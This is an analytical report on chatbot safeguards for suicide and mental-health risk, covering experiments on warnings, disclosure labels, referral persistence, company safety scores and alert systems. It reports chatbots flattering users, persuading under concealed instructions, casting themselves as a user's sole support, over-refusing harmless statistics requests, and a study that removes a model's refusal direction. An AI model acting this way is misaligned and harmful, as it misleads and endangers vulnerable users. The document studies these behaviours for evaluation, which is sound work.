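Sharma and colleagues queried the models directly, not through the companies' own apps, so their count would have missed the fixed line that ChatGPT shows its users: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Two studies have tested that line. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a one-sided ChatGPT article favoring trickle-down economics swayed American adults who did or didn't see the warning afterwards. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) gave medical students three ambiguous cases. After choosing a diagnosis, each student saw advice labeled as ChatGPT's that argued for the other one, with or without the warning.

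*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a slightly longer message that told people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. Participants answered hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They then saw advice from an AI model, some of it deliberately wrong, and could change their answers.

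The largest of these experiments concerned sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked people to discuss a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warned some participants that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

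| Study | People | With the warning, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Spearing and colleagues | 603, in six groups | No significant difference in how far the article swayed readers |
| Kıyak and colleagues | 186, in two groups | 15.9% of diagnoses changed, against 15.3% |
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | 400, in four groups | People resisted 56% of bad advice, against 44%, and followed 71% of good advice, against 66% |
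| Bo and colleagues, jars | The same 400 | No significant improvement in the balance of good and bad reliance |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2,610, in four groups | Moral trust in the chatbot fell by 0.18 standard deviations, but belief in being right fell by only 0.08 (not significant) |

The logic questions gave the most encouraging result, but it is fragile. Bo and colleagues tested three interventions on two tasks, scoring one task in three ways, and this was the only case where the balance of good and bad reliance improved significantly (p = .04). With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be luck. The participants had also just tried the question themselves, which many people don't do before asking a chatbot.

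The null results also have limits. The medical students rarely took the advice with or without a warning, so there was little reliance to reduce. The margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a change. The sycophancy experiment was much larger, but it does not rule out a benefit of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. A small effect may exist, but a large one looks unlikely in settings like these.

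Weaker studies point the same way. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, telling people to stay skeptical and check every piece of AI advice showed a benefit in only one of four experiments. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people how they would respond to 15 medical chats. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, but the researchers did not randomize the chats, and people may not do what they say they would.

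A warning can lower trust without lowering reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues found this with their banner. Spearing and colleagues found that a 174-word explanation of why AI text can mislead lowered trust in AI in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Trust appears to be a poor surrogate outcome here, because a company that surveyed its users about trust would conclude that such a warning worked.

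A likely reason is that people judge the particular answer they get, and a general warning doesn't help them do that. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, the credibility of advice depended more on whether it felt intuitive than on whether it came with an AI label or a nurse's name. Denecke and Gabarron's participants trusted inaccurate advice about two points less on a seven-point scale, so they could often tell that it was wrong. But they also missed many errors. For example, 36% agreed that an inaccurate answer about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate.

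### Reminding people of what they know

New York requires companion chatbots, which are built for ongoing personal relationships, to display a reminder that they aren't human at least once every three hours. California has a similar rule that focuses on minors. Supporters hope that users who remember they are talking to a machine will become less dependent on it.

Most people who use a chatbot are already aware that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults, run just before a European Union rule began requiring companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Each participant chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label before the chat and a banner throughout.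 The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, which is much stronger evidence that the label made little difference than a nonsignificant result alone.

In every group, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a plain banner, "This chatbot is AI, not human," which had no detectable effect on anything they measured.

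These participants were new to the chatbot, and someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may react differently. Such users don't seem to be confused about what they're talking to, either. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* reports that the users interviewed knew they weren't talking to a human and took comfort in the conversations anyway. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour and Chang, 2026) found that knowing a companion was artificial did not protect teenagers from guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress.

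Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo go further and argue that reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their case. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder might therefore encourage the dependence it is supposed to prevent. It might also make an isolated person feel more alone by pointing out that their one source of support isn't a person. In the most extreme case, the researchers warn, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the companion in its own reality.

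A reminder can hurt users even if it tells them nothing new. A widower knows that his wife is dead, but a letter addressed to her can still ruin his morning. The claim about confiding is harder to accept. If users already open up because they know the chatbot isn't human, it isn't obvious that hearing it again would make them open up more.

There is fairly good evidence that many attached users already know the chatbot isn't human, but the claims that reminders harm them are mostly untested. In an opinion paper, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite a young person's final message expressing a wish to join a chatbot. The message shows that such a wish can exist, but not that a reminder caused it. No published trial seems to have compared attached users who got repeated reminders with similar users who got none.

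So there is little reason to expect the mandated reminders to help much, and the argument that they do harm is no more than plausible. In Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo asks for research on the reminders' wording and timing but does not call for dropping them altogether. Timing seems the more promising of the two, because a three-hour reminder appears on the same schedule whether the chat is about homework or a bereavement.

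### TikTok's ninety seconds

TikTok set a default prompt for teenagers at 60 minutes of use a day, and then measured what it did. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, an experiment showed that average daily use fell from 108.5 minutes to 107. The effect is

(108.5 − 107) ÷ 108.5 = 1.5 ÷ 108.5 ≈ 1.4%

or ninety seconds a day. With the prompt in place, the average teenager still went 47 minutes past the hour.

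These figures come from internal documents cited in a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general, one of several state attorneys general who investigated the company. They became public partly by accident. Dawn reported that Kentucky Public Radio reconstructed the internal communications before a judge ordered the documents removed from the public record.

The documents also describe what TikTok hoped the prompt would achieve. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) quotes one measure of success as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage." The complaint lists three such measures and alleges that less screen time was not among them. It also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. A 10% cut would have been about 11 minutes a day, seven times the drop TikTok found.

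TikTok disputes this. Its spokesman, Alex Haurek, said in 2024 that the complaint picked out misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context, and he pointed to the default time limit as a safety feature the company had introduced voluntarily. Complaints are selective, and the full documents might make the 10% threshold look more innocent. But his reply is mostly about TikTok's motives, and a 1.4% drop is small whatever the company intended.

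An average can hide a benefit to a few people. If one teenager in 20 stopped half an hour earlier and the rest ignored the prompt, the average would also fall by 1.5 minutes, but the change might be well worth having for that one teenager. Minutes are also only a stand-in for things that matter more, such as sleep. To find out whether the prompt helped in these ways, TikTok would have needed to look at its heaviest users and at late-night use. On the published figures, the prompt comes close to safeguard theater, and this is one of the few cases where a company's own measurement supports that description. A chatbot company could run the same comparison on its break prompts.

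### When a warning works

A "contains peanuts" label works well for a person with an allergy because it gives them information they didn't have, applies to the particular package, and lets them put that package back on the shelf. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" lacks the first two advantages, because most users have already heard it and it isn't specific to the answer they are reading.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment shows how much new information can matter. A third group saw the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and its orders to hide its goal. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points, about half the usual shift. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that a mandated disclosure should state a system's purpose as well as the fact that it is AI. They also caution that the effect may fade as people get used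 to such messages, and that a disclosure of purpose is reliable only if the company supplying it is honest.

But in the sycophancy experiment, the banner also told people something they may not have known, and that wasn't enough. This may be because the banner said only that the chatbot "may" agree with them, while the British participants read exactly what their chatbot had been instructed to do. People may also find it easier to discount an argument about public policy than friendly reassurance that they were right to be angry with their sister. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning doesn't feel personal, since people readily accept that flattery works on others. A banner reading "This chatbot has instructions to take your side" would help separate these explanations, and it would have been accurate in their experiment.

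Warnings about specific content have worked better. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, correcting the misleading article's claims reduced its influence, and combining the correction with the earlier explanation of AI's weaknesses eliminated it. A chatbot can't correct mistakes it hasn't noticed, but it can often say which part of an answer is uncertain and what would settle it.

Warnings also need to be rare enough to stand out. Bo and colleagues point to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that keeps appearing for no reason, and suggest saving disclaimers for situations where errors are especially likely. The models that Reis and colleagues tested already do something similar, giving more urgent referrals for more urgent symptoms. For a user with a sore leg, "I am not a doctor" is accurate but doesn't help much. A more useful warning would be "I can't tell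 a pulled muscle from a blood clot from here, so if one calf is swollen and warm, get it checked today," because it gives the user a reason to doubt the answer and something to do about it.

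## Testing what a chatbot does after the first referral

Many people who get a crisis referral turn it down. Nepal and colleagues note that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, so the users who most need a referral are the most likely to refuse it. Neither the laws nor the usual safety tests specify what a chatbot should do when someone says no, but behavior tests can at least show what chatbots do now.

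In these tests, an AI model usually scores each reply against written definitions, and people check a sample of its scores. The user's messages can come from a fixed script, which is the same for every chatbot but can't adapt to the replies. If an AI model plays the user instead, it can react to the replies, but each chatbot then faces a slightly different conversation.

### Ten refusals and a change of subject

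In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians adapted from a standard suicide-risk scale. Five expressed a wish to be dead, five thoughts of suicide, and five an intention to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined ("No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you") and kept declining, up to ten times, until the chatbot stopped recommending it. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history.

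In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot's first reply contained a referral, and nearly all of those referrals named a specific service. A test of only the first reply would have found no difference between the products.

The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user first refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of a possible ten, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. Eight of the chatbots dropped the referral after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Yet 27% of all conversations still included a referral after the tenth refusal.

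The choice of chatbot mattered much more than the seriousness of the disclosure. Chatbots persisted with the referral through only 1.26 more refusals when a user announced an intention to act than when a user wished to be dead. Seriousness made a bigger difference after the change of subject, when chatbots returned to the referral in 68% of the conversations that had opened with an intention to act and 40% of those that had opened with a wish to be dead.

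Nepal and colleagues could compare two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in all five pairs the newer version persisted less. In the two OpenAI pairs, average persistence fell by about half. Other measurements from the same conversations make it less certain that these declines mean the safeguard got worse.

| Older and newer version | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked about safety |
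|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash | 99.3%, 89.3% | 99.3%, 96.7% | 2.0%, 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | 54.7%, 26.0% | 78.7%, 82.7% | 97.4%, 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna | 66.0%, 20.7% | 89.3%, 54.7% | 97.0%, 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 | 0%, 0% | 58.7%, 76.0% | 90.7%, 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 | 0%, 0% | 36.7%, 35.3% | 97.2%, 99.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranked last for persistence, but it asked about the user's safety in every reply to a refusal and returned to the referral in three-quarters of conversations. Gemini 3.7 Flash ranked first but almost never asked whether the user was safe, so a worried parent might well prefer Claude. The OpenAI models are more concerning because the newer versions also asked about safety less often once the subject had changed (in the Luna pair, the rate fell from 91% of replies to 54%).

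The persistence score may make some chatbots look worse than they are. The script moved on at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that skipped one referral to ask a question got the same score as one that had stopped making referrals altogether. The researchers also tested the models through the interface for software developers, with no system prompt. The companies' own apps add instructions and other safeguards, so the results describe the models better than they describe what an app's users see.

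### Repeat it, drop it or ask why

Dropping the referral after one refusal is hard to justify, since someone who says no may be undecided. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped referring sooner also more often presented themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered the first refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety in the same reply. Its words might comfort a frightened person, but they might also confirm the user's belief that nobody else is needed.

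Repeating the referral ten times isn't obviously better. The user has already seen the number, and a chatbot that answers every message with it gives an isolated person little reason to keep talking. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody has tested which kind of continued engagement leads people to seek help.

One suggestion is to borrow from gatekeeper training, which teaches laypeople to help someone who may be suicidal. In the best-known program, Question, Persuade, Refer, the helper asks directly about suicide, persuades the person to accept help, and connects them to it. Persuading mostly means finding out what keeps the person from accepting help and working on that problem with them. The helper aims to bring in other people rather than become the person's main support.

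By this standard, chatbots almost always do the last step and often do the first (73% of first replies asked about safety), but they usually skip the middle. Of the 8,818 replies to refusals that urged outside help, only 173, or 2.0%, asked about barriers to getting it. Even Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3, which asked most often, did so in only 12% of its replies to refusals. The script included openings for such questions. For example, a natural reply to the refusal "Talking to someone else isn't going to fix this" would be to ask what the person has already tried.

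The 2.0% is the most useful number in the study because asking about barriers is the step with some support, though thin, from the Koko and Dutch trials. It is also easy to change. But gatekeeper training is still a plausible but unproven model for chatbots. Nepal and colleagues cite a review in which programs to promote help-seeking improved people's attitudes toward getting help but did not, on average, make them more likely to get it. A trained teacher can also walk a student down the hall to a counselor, which a chatbot can't do.

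### When the signs are indirect or build up slowly

Nepal and colleagues' simulated users stated their wish to die outright, but real users are often vaguer. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues took 2,046 messages covering six kinds of crisis from public mental health datasets and sent each one three times to five models. An AI judge rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The models generally handled explicit disclosures well, but all five did worse when the signs of risk were indirect or ambiguous. All five also relied heavily on stock replies that often didn't fit the person's situation.

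Stock replies are a problem for testing as well as for users. A standard paragraph of sympathy followed by a hotline number would pass any test that only checks for a referral, whatever the user had written. The five models are old, so their failure rates are little guide to current products, but companies still test for this weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published report on the model's testing, describes tests in which no single message reveals the danger and the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. OpenAI found significant gains on these tests.

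Late in a long conversation, a model may give an answer it should have refused, but it may also withdraw from the user. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) measured this withdrawal in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. They recruited 43 American therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, one message at a time and in a different order. The participants put the messages in their own words and scored 829 replies from an open model, OLMo-2-32b. As the disclosures accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to say more, although clinical guidelines recommend the opposite.

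The model may have become less inviting because the risk rose or because the conversation got longer. The study design doesn't separate the two, since every new message also added a risk factor. The model might have changed in the same way over seven messages about gardening. The study also tested only one model, from early 2025. Still, it is a useful reminder that a chatbot can fail someone without saying anything dangerous.

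In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations selected because they were likely to cause failures. In May 2026, it reported that new training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it gave no starting point. If the share of safe responses rose by half, it could have gone from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. It can't have started above 67%, which is far below the 95% estimated in October. Either the second test was much harder or the models had become much less reliable in between. The first explanation is more likely, but then the two results can't show a trend.

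*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions of companion apps and general-purpose chatbots side by side, which few studies have done. An AI model played six characters, from teenagers to an older person, with language and circumstances adapted to Singapore. Some conversations involved thoughts of suicide, and others an explicit plan. Across 960 conversations of 20 turns each, companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviors per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. Companion apps behaved harmfully in both kinds of conversation, but they were much more likely to glorify suicide or move the user closer to acting when the user had a plan.

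The type of product explains less than those averages suggest. Among the general-purpose chatbots, Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0 harmful behaviors, GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. Without Grok, the general-purpose average would be below 3. Three of the four companion configurations were Character.AI characters that the researchers picked, including one called Bully Cheerleader, so a different selection would have produced a different average.

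The scoring has limits too. Six experts largely endorsed the definitions of harmful and protective behavior, but that doesn't show that the AI judge applied them as the experts would have. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which might favor a model from the same company. A conversation counted as free of harm if the chatbot did nothing wrong, even if it did nothing helpful. These limits are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Claude Sonnet 5 and the companion apps, but they could easily affect the order of products with similar scores.

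### Refusing less doesn't make a model safer

Models are trained to refuse harmful requests. Someone who discloses suicidal thoughts isn't asking for anything harmful, but the wording overlaps with that of harmful requests, and a refusal can feel like being turned away. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of models to see whether the models confuse the disclosures with the requests.

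While a model processes text, its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a vector. Goel and colleagues averaged these vectors over ordinary harmful requests and over harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, d, is a "refusal direction." It predicted fairly well which disclosures of suicidal thoughts two small models would refuse, even though no example about suicide or self-harm had gone into it. The researchers then removed the direction from the model's internal state h:

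h′ = h − (h · d̂) d̂

Here d̂ is d scaled to length one, and h · d̂ measures how strongly the state points in the direction of d. On a set of Reddit posts that included many the model had refused, the change cut refusals and deflections by Llama 3.1 8B from 34.0% to 0.3%. But the share of replies with at least one risky feature, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information, rose from 48.2% to 71.9%, which suggests that refusal was not the whole problem.

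Instructions written with clinicians worked much better. The researchers gave eight models instructions on how to acknowledge a disclosure, check immediate safety and help the person find support. This significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of 24 comparisons and reduced refusals in the models that had refused most. In one of the small models, Phi-4-mini, the researchers then added the refusal-related part back while keeping the instructions. Refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but risky replies rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the model replied rather than from the drop in refusals.

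The instructions and the scoring rubric ask for similar things, so part of the improvement may come from telling the models what they would be graded on. The models also answered single posts rather than continuing conversations. Even so, the result is encouraging for companies, because rewriting instructions is far easier than retraining a model.

### What "compliant" means in a company's score

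The most widely quoted company result is from OpenAI's October 2025 update. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version of GPT-5 was 91% compliant, compared with 77% for the previous version. "Compliant" means a reply followed OpenAI's own guides to ideal and undesired behavior. Outside clinicians reviewed the guides, and automated graders scored the replies. OpenAI picked the conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often ordinary replies fail.

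Clinicians also rated replies themselves and found 52% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o, an older model than the one in the automated comparison. Across this and related topics, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which is modest because two people choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree half the time. Since clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the replies, a score of 91% mostly measures how closely a model follows OpenAI's policy, which may or may not match what a given clinician would want.

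OpenAI's system cards often use a less demanding measure called "not_unsafe," which a reply passes if it doesn't break the rules, even if it is cold or useless. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 reports this measure for the same two versions of GPT-5. Both scored 0.893 on replies about the intention to self-harm, but the score for withholding self-harm instructions rose from 0.858 to 0.943 with the update. Someone could describe the same update as a big improvement or as no improvement, depending on which test they chose.

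Later models have not improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests in which a simulated user talks with the model over many turns. On self-harm, the model that ran ChatGPT from June scored 0.967, and its August replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.901. Since the score is the share of individual replies that break no rule, the rate of violations tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. In a conversation with ten replies, the chance of at least one violation would be

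1 − 0.967¹⁰ ≈ 29% for the June model

1 − 0.901¹⁰ ≈ 65% for the August model

if violations were independent. They probably cluster in the worst conversations, which would make both figures lower. But anyone who reads 0.901 as "nine in ten conversations go well" is likely to be too optimistic about these deliberately hard cases.

OpenAI called the drop statistically significant and released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model online, and it said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The simulated users may have been tougher than real ones. The online trial may also have included too few people at risk to reveal a change in something so rare.

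GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all of OpenAI's safety tests. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists further updates to the smaller GPT-6 models in October. By then the measure had changed again, to a "safe completion rate." OpenAI cautions that its graders, test sets and policies change over time, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable. For example, the 91% from October 2025 and the 0.901 from August 2026 measure different things, although they are almost identical.

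Anthropic's record is similarly uneven. In tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged the replies of Claude Opus 4.5 appropriate in 86% of cases and those of Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. The 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported some regressions in this area, which Anthropic says it largely dealt with by updating the system prompt on Claude.ai. The next system card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports mixed results across safety tests in general, and Anthropic again credits the system prompt with improving how the model handled harmful requests.

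If the fix is in the prompt, a test without the prompt will miss it. That may make Claude look worse in Nepal and colleagues' study than it is for people who use Claude.ai. But other companies build products on these models, and their users don't get Claude.ai's prompt. A thorough evaluation would test both the model without the prompt and the finished product.

### Simulated users and real ones

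Slingshot AI's audit of its mental health chatbot, Ash, is one of the few public comparisons of test results with real use. Stamatis and colleagues ran Ash through several published tests and examined 20,000 real conversations. Ash and every GPT-5 model passed the simplest test, which checks whether a model refuses plainly dangerous requests, at least 99.9% of the time, so it no longer distinguishes between these models. On a harder set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time, rising to 10% after a follow-up message gave an innocent-sounding excuse. In the real conversations, the reviewers found only three failures, all involving self-harm rather than suicide risk.

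These results are compatible because a simulated test can show how a model behaves under pressure that few users apply, while an audit shows how it usually behaves with users. A company needs simulated tests because rare failures matter when millions of people use a product, and it needs audits because testers can't foresee everything people will write. The audit's count of failures is still a lower bound, because clinicians read only conversations that an AI judge had flagged, and all of the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data.

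Employees of Slingshot, which sells Ash, wrote most of the paper, so its choice of measures deserves attention. One test used 30 questions related to suicide and counted how often each model answered directly. Ash did so 11% of the time and the GPT-5 models between 54% and 68%. The paper's abstract cites this result as part of its evidence that Ash produces less harmful content. But some of the questions were requests for public statistics. Clinicians had rated these requests as very low risk, and refusing them protects nobody. The GPT-5 models answered all of them, and Ash answered 5%.

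The audit counted a conversation as a success if crisis resources appeared anywhere in it, a standard that all 17 chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' study also met. Slingshot could learn more by finding conversations in which a real user declined the referral and categorizing what Ash did next.

One of the three failures shows why even a perfect score would not establish whether the safeguards protect users. Ash had talked a user through an urge to self-harm without giving a hotline number, so the audit counted the conversation as a failure. The user later left a grateful comment saying that the urge had passed. One comment is weak evidence, and the urge might have passed anyway. But a reply can fail the test and still help the user, and presumably a reply can also pass without helping.

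None of these studies compared what happened to people who used high-scoring and low-scoring chatbots. A good score is therefore a surrogate outcome, and its link to whether people reach help or attempt suicide is untested. Goel and colleagues warn against assuming that fewer flagged replies mean better outcomes for people with suicidal thoughts. Bad scores are easier to act on, because if a chatbot encourages a simulated teenager to carry out a plan, its maker has enough reason to fix it without waiting for an outcome study.

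## Deciding when to bring in other people or stop the conversation

A chatbot can't stay with someone in person overnight or drive them to a hospital, so some safeguards bring in other people. An employee may read the conversation, a parent or friend may get an alert, or the company may call the police. Other safeguards stop the conversation or keep some people from starting one. All of these steps could do far more good than giving a hotline number, but also far more damage when the system has misjudged the user.

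### One alarm in eight

Suppose again that 0.15% of a million weekly users, or 1,500 people, are at risk. A classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else:

1,500 × 0.95 = 1,425 right alarms

998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985 false alarms

1,425 ÷ (1,425 + 9,985) ≈ 12.5%

About one alarm in eight is right, slightly more than for the classifier in the earlier example, which caught only 90% of the people at risk. Most alarms come from the huge number of users who are not at risk, so catching a few more at-risk users barely changes the share of alarms that are right.

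Whether one in eight is good enough depends on what happens next. Acting on an alarm does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

where p is the share of alarms that are right, B is the average benefit to a person at risk, and H is the average harm to a person who isn't. At 12.5%, the benefit has to be at least seven times the harm. A banner could pass this test even if it helps only slightly, because an unneeded phone number costs the other seven people very little. A police visit would almost certainly fail it, with officers turning up at seven wrong doors for every right one.

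A company can raise p by setting a stricter threshold or by having people check the alarms. The rates in this table are invented, like those above.

| Who decides | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share right | At risk but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier alone | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% | 75 |
| A stricter classifier (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.05%) | 900 | 499 | 64% | 600 |
| The original classifier, then a reviewer who upholds 90% of right alarms and 5% of false ones | 1,283 | 499 | 72% | 217 |

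The stricter classifier and the reviewers make the same number of false accusations, but the reviewers find 383 more people at risk, which is a good argument for human review. However, strangers would read the private conversations of 9,985 people a week who were never in danger. At ten minutes per alarm, review would also require about 48 full-time reviewers per million users, or 43,000 for a product with ChatGPT's 900 million. No company is likely to hire that many, so only the most alarming conversations will reach a person. The 72% may also be optimistic, since a reviewer reads the same words as the classifier and can mistake the same dark joke for a sign of danger.

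Even 72% would be a poor basis for sending the police. At ChatGPT's size, 499 wrong visits per million users would come to about 450,000 a week. Even a correct alarm only identifies someone who is thinking about suicide, which is very different from identifying someone who will attempt it that night. Partnership on AI says that any assessment has low power to predict real-world suicide and self-harm.

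A police visit may also not help a person who really is at risk. Saltz and Leibowicz report that "active rescue," in which emergency services intervene whether or not the person wants them to, can be especially dangerous for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. As of early 2026, they knew of no AI company that reported users to the police over suicide or self-harm. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not do so, out of respect for users' privacy.

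### Telling a parent or a friend

An alert to someone the user knows, such as OpenAI's messages to parents and trusted contacts, is gentler than a police visit, and the recipient may be able to stay with the user. Letting adults nominate their own contact solves much of the privacy problem, because they have already agreed to that person hearing about a crisis. But the most isolated users may have nobody to nominate.

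California's new Adam's Law requires a company to act when it determines that a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm. The company must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, offer the child a quick connection to a crisis line such as 988, or do both, according to the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). This is less strict than Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which said that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning his suicide.

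A company that builds the helpline button never has to alert a parent in advance. It must give notice, where practicable, only once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on the child's conversations with the chatbot. An earlier draft was stricter and required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of substantial risk, according to an analysis of that draft, California Legislature's *SB 1119*.

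The final version may be better, since some children are in danger because of their parents. The law drops the notice if it would put the child at risk of serious harm. But a company would have to recognize such a family from a chat log, which is hard to do reliably.

Alerts can also make people say less. The law requires companies to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of danger. That is only fair, but a teenager who reads the warning may decide to keep quiet. Suppose the chatbot's ordinary response helps 2% of those who disclose suicidal thoughts, and adding an alert raises this to 3%. If more than a third of them stop disclosing because of the alert, it does more harm than good overall:

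(1 − 1/3) × 3% = 2%

No published study seems to have measured either number for a chatbot. But many reluctant Koko users feared that someone would call the police, so the risk is worth taking seriously. Most teenagers are less afraid of a parent than of a police officer, but some aren't.

### Handing the user to a counselor

A doctor who thinks a patient is at high risk of suicide has a duty to act, and can sometimes hold the patient against their will, but chatbots have no such duty. In Coast Reporter's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries*, the physician Ateev Mehrotra complained in 2025 that chatbots usually "put it right back on the person" by telling them to call a hotline.

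A middle course is a warm handoff, the clinical term for one caregiver connecting a patient directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found it significantly more effective than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. As of early 2026, they knew of no AI company that connected users directly to human support over suicide or self-harm.

Adam's Law pushes companies in this direction from July 2027, but "streamlined access" to a helpline could mean a button that dials 988. The button would remove a step, and the arithmetic at the start of the report suggests that getting more people to make contact is very valuable. But the user would still have to repeat everything to a stranger. In a real handoff, the chatbot could offer to pass on a short, user-approved summary and stay in the conversation until a counselor answers.

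False alarms are also much less of a problem when users can decline a handoff. If the system offers one to all 11,410 people it flags, most of the 9,985 who aren't at risk will say no, but so will many of the 1,425 who are. Partnership on AI lists users' preference for continuing to talk to the AI among the industry's unsolved problems.

### Care that has worked outside chatbots

Clinicians have tested several kinds of help that continue after the immediate crisis, including safety plans, which Claude's crisis banner may offer through Koko. *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department* (Stanley et al., 2018) covered 1,640 patients at nine American veterans' hospitals. At five hospitals, staff wrote a safety plan with each patient, then phoned to check on them and revise the plan. Over six months, 3.03%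 of these patients showed suicidal behavior, compared with 5.29% of those who received usual care at the other four. That is one fewer patient with suicidal behavior for every 44 treated. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

*Effectiveness of Brief Intervention and Contact for Suicide Attempters* (Fleischmann et al., 2008) reports a randomized trial of 1,867 people treated in emergency departments in five low- and middle-income countries after a suicide attempt. Half received usual care. The other half received usual care plus a one-hour information session and nine follow-up calls or visits over 18 months. In that time, 0.2% of the people who received the follow-up died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of the usual-care group.

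Those percentages rest on about 20 deaths, and other trials have been less encouraging. *Letters, green cards, telephone calls and postcards* (Milner and colleagues, 2015) pooled trials of brief contact. The odds of another episode of self-harm or attempted suicide were 13% lower with contact, but the margin of error ran from 26% lower to 4% higher. Brief contact probably helps some people, but the effect is unlikely to be as large everywhere as in the five-country trial.

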